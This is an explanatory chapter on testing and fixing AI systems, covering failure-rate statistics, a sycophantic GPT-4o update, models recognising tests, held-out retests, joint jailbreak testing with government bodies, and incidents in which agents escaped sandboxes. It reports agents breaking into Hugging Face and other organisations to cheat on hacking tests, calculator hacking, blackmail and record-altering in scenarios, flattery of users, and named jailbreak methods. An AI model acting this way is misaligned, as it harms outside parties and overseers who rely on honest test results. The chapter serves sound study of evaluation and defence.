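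A test that finds no failures is easy to misread. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 0 failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be close to 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, an assistant that received 100,000 hostile emails a day would fail on about ten of them.

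The threshold should depend on the harm from one failure and the number of chances for it to happen. The top of the confidence interval should fall below it, not just the measured rate. If the lab requires a rate below 2%, 3 failures in 300 trials give a measured rate of 1%, but the interval reaches almost 3%, so the team needs more trials. The people who decide on release should set the threshold before anyone runs the test, because people who have already seen the result tend to choose a threshold just above it.

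### Why attackers break the arithmetic

All these figures assume that the test emails and future emails are drawn at random from the same pool. That is roughly true of accidents, but an attacker tries one phrasing after another, keeps the one that works and sends it to everybody. If one phrasing in 50,000 gets through, a team that runs 30,000 random trials will more likely than not miss it, while an attacker who finds it may then succeed nearly every time. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the chance that a random test email works, but not on the chance that a determined person gets in.

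Labs can narrow this gap by allowing the attacker several tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged per query. The results are compatible because the tests use different attacks, but someone who saw only the 99.79% figure would probably think the problem was nearly solved. A success rate is of little use to the people deciding on a release unless it comes with the number of attempts and a description of the attacker, and even then it covers only the attacks that testers tried.

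### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem can also go unmeasured when testers feel that something is wrong but nobody writes a test for it. The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks in place. Staff ran automated evaluations of chat performance, personality and abilities such as maths and coding. Experts also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had evaluations of deception and hallucination, but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company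 looked at their ratings and usage. OpenAI reserved full red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so a routine personality update would not normally have had it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and one called HH stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because its answers were geared too much toward prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

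OpenAI's own account is milder. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in Slack but nobody recorded it as a test result. In that case, the warning that reached the decision-makers would not have named sycophancy as the problem.

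OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation to settle the matter, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI says it had to choose between trusting good evaluation and A/B test results and acting on the testers' subjective concerns, and that it launched because users had responded well.

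The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users were soon posting examples, including ChatGPT's opinion that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, GG, was also somewhat sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

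OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. A fuller account on May 2 did mention them, and explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Together with other changes that had looked good individually, this had probably weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Because the model had been trained partly on users' approval, which the A/B test also measured, the test's good result was weak evidence against a complaint that the model was sycophantic.

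In a blog post with the same title as the account, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. Slightly odd models are common, it is hard to say what is odd about them, and researchers have learned to trust what they can measure. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of favourable signals. It is also unclear how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and a lab that stopped every time they did might never release a model.

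An evaluation team could have measured what the testers had sensed. Once testers complained of excessive praise, the team could have written a few hundred prompts asking for opinions on good and bad business plans, poems and decisions, and compared HH's answers with those of older models. This would probably have taken days, and the soggy cereal cafe would have made a good test case. The team would have needed to compare HH with more than just GG, because HH would have looked better than it was next to GG alone.

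### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to offer an optional "alpha" phase for volunteer users, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations, and explain even small updates, including their known limitations.

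The evaluation appeared within about three months. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main chat model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live measurements are more convincing than the offline one because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train the model, and a model can learn to get good scores from a particular scorer.

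OpenAI then expanded its tests. In October 2025 it published results from new evaluation sets after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and by November, according to OpenAI, its standard checks before release covered both mental health and emotional reliance. But a worse score did not automatically stop a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant shipped with what OpenAI called a slight regression from the October model on its offline mental health test, though it still scored better than the August model. These tests use conversations close to a worst case, so a small drop may not have mattered much to ordinary users. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a critical review, noted declines on both the mental health and emotional reliance tests and still found that the model flattered users too much.

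OpenAI has made progress on documenting smaller launches, and in August 2026 it published safety evaluations alongside an incremental update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. The GPT-6 Astra card, a month later, includes results on mental health and emotional reliance, but its sections on safety, health and alignment contain no separate sycophancy score, so readers can't track sycophancy scores from GPT-4o to the present.

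The promise to act on a tester's unease is the most important one and the hardest to check, because a launch that OpenAI quietly stopped would leave no system card. There is some reason to doubt the promise, because a reorganisation in August 2025 put the people who had sensed the problem in the group whose models they would be criticising. Their team, Model Behavior, had about 14 people and became part of Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*.

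### When tests and real use disagree

Even the right evaluation, run thousands of times, can give a lab a wrong idea of what users will see. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual behaviour at OpenAI in June 2026. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and later compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, with users' identifying details removed.

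For comparison, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", difficult cases from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. The company had relied on these prompts for system cards and launch decisions. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7, about as well as chance, while the replayed conversations did so in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to matter to a lab that wants to know whether its new model will behave better or worse than the old one. The challenging prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles difficult cases, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

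Another possible reason for the gap is that models can tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as one or the other. It labelled 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

There is stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that recognising them improves their behaviour. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in tests than elsewhere. But it found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual test scenarios, and stopped treating the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness was making GPT-5 more honest.

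This awareness has grown since. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo said that, given those rates and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Realistic material reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra, 9.6% of the runs showed awareness of a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI then excluded the tasks where either Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So stated awareness does not seem to explain the improvement, though a model may notice a test without writing it down.

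Replaying old traffic also has limits. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system. Across all 20 categories, the method was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, because many rates had hardly moved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and says that rarer dangers still need red teaming and targeted tests.

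For the email assistant, replaying old mail would show everyday mistakes better than 300 invented attacks would, but it would be nearly useless for testing the hidden line if no real user had yet received one. A team that only measures could report both results accurately and still miss whatever it had no category for, as OpenAI's evaluators did with sycophancy. Evaluators once had no category for calculator hacking either. Researchers later found it in GPT-5.1 by running an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour over the replayed conversations, and OpenAI could have known about it before release. An evaluation team therefore needs time to read transcripts without a scoring sheet, and a red teamer who thinks an assistant is "slightly off" needs someone with the time to build a test for it.

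## Getting a failure fixed and checking the fix

The evaluation team now knows that hidden instructions work in 24 of its 300 test emails, but the mitigation engineers need more than a failure rate to fix the problem. They need the failing emails, the records of what the assistant did, and an assessment of how serious the failure is compared with everything else on their list. They also need to know which failures share a cause, because one repair may fix 30 leaks that come through the same weakness.

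Sorting findings this way often takes more work than producing them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings about software flaws to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. (Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after such a project.)

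### Choosing a repair

The engineers can retrain the model, filter what goes in or out, monitor what the assistant does, or limit what it can reach.

| Repair | In the email assistant | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teach the model to ignore orders inside mail | Can work against attacks that nobody has written down | Slow, and may change other behaviour |
| Filter | Block or clean suspicious mail before the model reads it | Quick to add and to remove | Attackers reword, and real mail gets lost |
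| Monitoring | Watch for odd actions, such as forwarding a payslip to a stranger | Doesn't depend on recognising the attack | May react too late, and someone has to read the alerts |
| Access limit | Stop the assistant from writing to new addresses | Contains the harm even when the attack works | Removes something users want |

Filters are the better choice when a fix is needed quickly, but a severe failure is a reason to limit the system's access. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model can produce any output once it reads untrusted text, and can reveal any private information in its input. On that assumption, retraining and filters only make the payslip leak rarer. When they fail, limiting where the assistant can send mail still keeps the payslip from the stranger.

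Engineers can also combine repairs. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component, which could let a malicious video file reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component, which removed the known flaw. They also moved it into an environment isolated from those systems, which should reduce the damage from any later flaw.

Most fixes have a downside for users. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft reported how often its Phi-3 family of small language models refused prompts, using 200 harmful and 250 harmless ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. Someone who saw only the results for harmful prompts would prefer Phi-3-small, and might not expect users to complain that it refuses harmless requests.

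### Repairs that stop only the reported example

If an engineer tried to fix the payslip leak by deleting white text, the assistant would still follow the same instruction in pale grey. Retraining can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to see. The model may learn to reject the phrases in its training examples without learning not to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws in ordinary software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else, and few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added code that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Labs have released stronger models since, so the success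 rate may be out of date. But human engineers can make the same mistake when their work is considered finished once a test passes.

In earlier experiments, models from several labs resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts in invented scenarios. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Researchers then tested agents in a broad range of new simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, according to a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The new scenarios tested different behaviour, so these findings don't prove that the fix failed, but they do show that good results on the old scenarios don't guarantee good behaviour in new ones.

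### The retest

Suppose the engineers in the email case choose retraining. Before they start, the evaluation team sorts its 300 emails by how the attack works, into ten families of 30. In one family, for example, the instruction is invisible to a human reader, and in another the attacker poses as the user's employer. The team gives seven families to the engineers and withholds three.

The team withholds whole families of emails because the emails within a family are so alike. If the engineers trained the model on 21 emails from a family, it would probably resist the other nine too, and the team would learn nothing about how the model handles new kinds of attack.

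| Attack families | Failures before repair | Failures after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shared with the engineers | 17 of 210 (8.1%) | 0 of 210 (0%) |
| Three withheld | 7 of 90 (7.8%) | 6 of 90 (6.7%) |
| All ten together | 24 of 300 (8.0%) | 6 of 300 (2.0%) |

A report that gave only the bottom row would accurately show failures falling by three quarters. But the withheld attacks still work almost as often as before, and a real attacker has no reason to stick to the seven families that the engineers studied. The combined rate also depends on how many families the team shared. If it had shared nine and withheld one, the same repair would probably have looked even better, leaving about 2 failures in 300, or 0.7%.

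Ninety emails are too few to rule out that the repair helped a little on withheld attacks. If it had cut the true failure rate in half, from 7.8% to 3.9%, a test of this size would still show six or more failures about one time in seven. But if the true rate were 2%, as the combined figure suggests, six or more failures would turn up only about once in a hundred tests. The team should also look at each withheld family separately, because if all six failures came from one of them, the repair may have worked on the other two.

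The evaluation team can withhold the 90 emails from the engineers and still tell them that the repair didn't generalize. The engineers might then add an access limit, which doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and ask for another test.

### Keeping the withheld attacks secret

The evaluation team should normally hold the withheld attacks and run the test that decides whether a fix is accepted, as long as it doesn't report to the executive responsible for the fix. A red teamer who works beside the engineers every day is a poor choice for this role, because it is hard to help a colleague debug a filter for weeks without hinting at what it misses. For the most serious dangers, an outside body could hold another set of attacks that nobody at the lab has seen.

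The engineers can still rerun the shared families to check their own work, and the red team should use its knowledge of how the repair works to design new attacks. These matter because even a withheld email stays the same after the repair, while a real attacker adjusts to the defence. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defences against the same kind of failure as the payslip leak, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks that adapt to the defence.

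A withheld set can leak into training without anyone cheating. Someone may save it in the folder that holds the training data, or use the same language model and the same instructions to write both sets. If a lab publishes the test, a web crawler may add it to the next model's training data. Suppose the 90 withheld emails had leaked and the retest had shown 0 failures in 300. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would conclude that the true rate was probably below 1%, even though new kinds of attack might still work 7% of the time.

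A secret test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineers submit a dozen versions of the assistant and keep the one with the best score, they have fitted it to those 90 emails without reading any of them. Models can come to recognise a test as well. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Willison quotes its explanation. The tests were many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour. An evaluation team therefore needs to keep adding new attacks, and should move old ones to the shared set.

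A lab may also want proof that nobody swapped hard attacks for easy ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that before the company reveals a software flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the flaw's full description. If anyone changes the description later, the hash no longer matches. An evaluation team could file a hash of its withheld emails before the repair begins. The hash would not show whether an engineer had seen the emails, so the team would still need to control who can open them.

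### Break-fix cycles at Microsoft

One fix and one retest are rarely enough. Microsoft used a five-stage "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models, released in 2024. Engineers assembled safety training data, trained the model on it, and ran evaluations to choose the most promising versions. The AI Red Team then attacked those versions, and its findings and the evaluation results showed where the model was still weak. The engineers wrote new training data for those weaknesses, and the cycle began again.

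The red team worked independently of the engineers who did the safety training. It played an ordinary user who asks for harmful content directly, and a somewhat more skilled one who uses well-known jailbreaks or encoded text. It tried single prompts and longer conversations. Its categories of harm came from a company-wide standard and did not necessarily match those in the training data, so the engineers could not simply train the model to pass the red team's tests.

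After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts the red team had used. It had also written some of the training data to fix problems the red team had reported. Like the 75% improvement in the bottom row of the email table, this figure doesn't separate weaknesses the engineers knew about from ones they didn't. It shows that the cycle fixed much of what the red team found, but it is weaker evidence about attacks the red team hadn't tried.

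Other evidence on that is mixed. Microsoft's red team later tested Phi-3.5, the next version, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. Bullwinkel and colleagues were surprised by how well the safety training, which Microsoft had done only in English, carried over to the other languages. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four.

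Microsoft's cycle falls between a one-way report and purple teaming. In a one-way report, the red team describes the failure, moves on to the next product, and may never see the repair. This takes little effort and keeps the red team from absorbing the defenders' assumptions, but a repair can create a new weakness that nobody is looking for. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continual attack and defence may make attacks require more resources than a single round of red teaming would. They base this on experience and don't compare results from the two methods.

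### What separate defenders missed

During an eight-month assessment in 2023 called SILENTSHIELD, a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into the network of a large civilian federal organisation. The test began in secret and ended as purple teaming. CISA published an unusually detailed account of it in 2024.

The team got in through a web server that lacked an available security update, and promptly told its contacts at the organisation. The organisation took more than two weeks to install the update and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers, which left the attackers inside.

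Five months into the assessment, the organisation's security centre still did not appear to be investigating the intrusion, and CISA told it what was going on. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network, but the security centre didn't know. Its staff weren't monitoring one kind of network traffic because they believed their parent organisation was. They also couldn't quickly change the rules for detecting intruders, because several IT teams were responsible for the tools.

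The repairs were too narrow as well. After the defenders found one of the red team's malicious programs, they wrote a rule to detect it. The rule found several similar programs but none of the red team's other six remote-control tools. The organisation was used to catching its own internal red team, whose habits it knew, and an attacker with different habits got past nearly all of its detection. An AI lab that tests every repair against the same few red teamers could also fail to catch attackers who work differently.

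In the last three months the two sides met weekly. CISA withheld details such as file names and the machines it had broken into, so the defenders would have to build and test their own ways of finding intruders. The defenders got faster at responding to known techniques and found methods they had missed before. Close cooperation therefore doesn't require the attackers to share everything. But CISA was describing its own programme at a single organisation and gave no figures for the improvement.

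### Joint work with government testers

Some of the best-documented purple teaming at AI labs involves two government bodies: CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what AISI received for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
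- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- internal guidance on what counts as misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations

OpenAI also switched off certain safeguards during testing, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts, which let AISI examine one layer of defence at a time without its testers being locked out. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week.

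AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and retrained some of its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content. Some of the weaknesses lay in the product's configuration, which let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have fixed these weaknesses, because the content never reached them.

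CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later found that an attacker could combine them with a technique for hijacking the agent, take control of the computer the agent was using, and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had filed a one-way report after its first look, OpenAI would probably have treated the flaws as minor.

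Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Anthropic gave testers early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them design documents and lists of known weaknesses. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to working. They found that they could get material past an early classifier by falsely claiming a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place.

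AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it in-depth access. It is harder to tell how much the repairs achieved, and neither company published success rates from before and after them. OpenAI improved its monitors using jailbreaks that AISI had found, then tested them against the same jailbreaks, which is like retesting only the seven shared families. AISI's continued attacks are better evidence because they were new. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

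Results from 2026 are less encouraging. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying the final fix. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Even when it works closely with expert testers, a lab may block every reported attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

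### Deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the responsible company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, whether or not it has been fixed. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that attackers may already know about a flaw, and that a deadline gives companies a clear incentive to repair it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days.

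Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, companies fixed 351 (93.4%), declined to fix 14, and had not yet fixed the other 11 (Schoen, 2022). The average repair time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. In 2021, companies missed the deadline and its 14-day grace period only once. The deadlines probably helped, but Schoen had no comparison group and warned that companies may act faster on Project Zero's reports both because they trust the team and because it will publish.

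For 75 flaws in three web browsers, developers took an average of only 8.8 days to produce a public patch, but another 37.3 days to release it to users. Willis (2025) describes a further delay between one company fixing a component and other companies adopting the fix in products that use it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now announces the report without technical details, so that those companies know to expect a fix. It also waits 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix.

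An AI lab that runs a model on its own servers can avoid much of this delay by updating the model for everyone at once. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights, because many of them will keep using the old copy. A lab's own red team usually can't threaten to publish a finding, but the lab could create some of the same pressure by automatically sending any serious finding to a senior executive if nobody has fixed it by a set date.

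### The backlog of 2026

Deadlines work only if someone has time to make the fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic or these firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629.

In May, the same dashboard had shown 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The share of reported flaws with a patch has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of the unpatched flaws may not be real, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for all reports.

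VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The company, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 repairs, with only 15 since early September, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings in the same period. Anthropic's own total is 629 repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. VulnCheck counted flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Repairs lag far behind discoveries on either count.

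Poor reports make the queue longer. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 the maintainer examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings don't help anyone decide what to fix first. Cornelißen's own, much smaller service checks each finding and supplies proof before reporting it, and he says developers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it has reported.

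AI labs can build up the same kind of queue internally, because an automated attacker may find thousands of working prompts overnight. Many will exploit the same few weaknesses, so sorting them by weakness before repairs begin would save the engineers a great deal of time. The lab could then count a weakness as fixed only when new attacks on it fail too.

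## Who is responsible for the test environment

Testing a model can do harm even before its release. If the evaluation team tests an email assistant from an account that can send real mail, a successful attack could make it email a payslip to a stranger. The payslip would presumably be fake, but a model that gets onto the internet during a test of its hacking ability can damage a company unconnected to the test.

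Evaluators often switch off the filters that customers' versions of a model have, despite the risk, because they want to know the most that the model can do. A model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test whatever its ability, and an attacker may later find a way around the refusals. With the filters off, evaluators rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from everything outside the exercise.

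Labs have built much of their monitoring around customers, so a model under test may also be running without monitoring. This is harder to justify than turning off the filters, because a filter that blocks hacking would interfere with a measurement of hacking, while an alarm that goes off when the model leaves the sandbox would affect only runs that had already gone wrong.

Several groups could be responsible for the test environment, and each can reasonably assume that another is watching it. The evaluation team knows what the model is supposed to reach but may not know how the network works. Security staff know the network, but strange activity during a hacking test may look to them like the test working as intended. Mitigation engineers know how to monitor a model, but they usually work on the product.

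### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to cheat on the test. OpenAI ran the test in its own research environment, without the filters it uses for customers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI does not name the team that owned this environment. Its research network had security alarms, and staff saw signs of trouble three times before the alert that led them to stop the test.

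| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, evidence that agents had taken control of a shared internal server | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
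| July 19 | Unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, stopped the test, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the shutdown. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Part of the problem was that information didn't reach the leaders in charge of incident response. An "internal team", which OpenAI doesn't identify, saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but in early July those leaders still didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

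The June 27 decision is the hardest to assess because OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, whom they advised, or who ultimately decided. The staff may have thought that a model scanning a network during a hacking test was doing what the evaluators had asked.

The July 5 repair stopped only the reported example. On July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

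Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and staff linked it to the break-in only after they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI's alarms protected the company itself, but a lab that tests hacking ability also needs an alarm for harm to other people.

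An outside investigation covered only part of this. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what staff knew in May and June.

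In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misaligned models. The label affects which team gets the work. A security team will close the flaw in the server, while an alignment team will change how the model learns.

The evaluation team was also partly responsible. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and when OpenAI checked, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators routinely remove broken tasks, and doing so here might have prevented much of the trouble.

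OpenAI's mitigation engineers had already built tools that might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its customer set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. A second model that reviews risky actions for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, knowing what to look for. Still, it could have used the reviewing model during the test, at least to alert someone.

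OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all work with the internal model that was mainly responsible. It then restricted network access across its research systems, required stronger isolation for risky tests, and began building a tool to let responders quickly halt a whole class of evaluations. It also plans a more central process for handling incidents, which it announced within weeks of reorganising its safety teams.

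### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases the company found. It found a fourth in August. In each case, a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete a hacking exercise that its instructions described as a simulation with no internet access.

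An outside company, Irregular, built all four test environments. Anthropic supplied the instructions, including the false statement about internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open without either of them knowing. Anthropic doesn't specify which of its teams should have checked the connection, or whether the companies had agreed who would do it. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't establish which of its teams will check next time.

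No one at either company noticed the incidents at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July. The earliest of the first three incidents went undiscovered for about three months, and the fourth, from January, for about seven. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. Most of the delay came before anyone started looking for the evidence, which was in the transcripts all along.

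The first search also missed some transcripts. Staff came across the fourth incident while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In April, the same month as the earliest of the three incidents in the July report, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), adding that the gap was worst for tests run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

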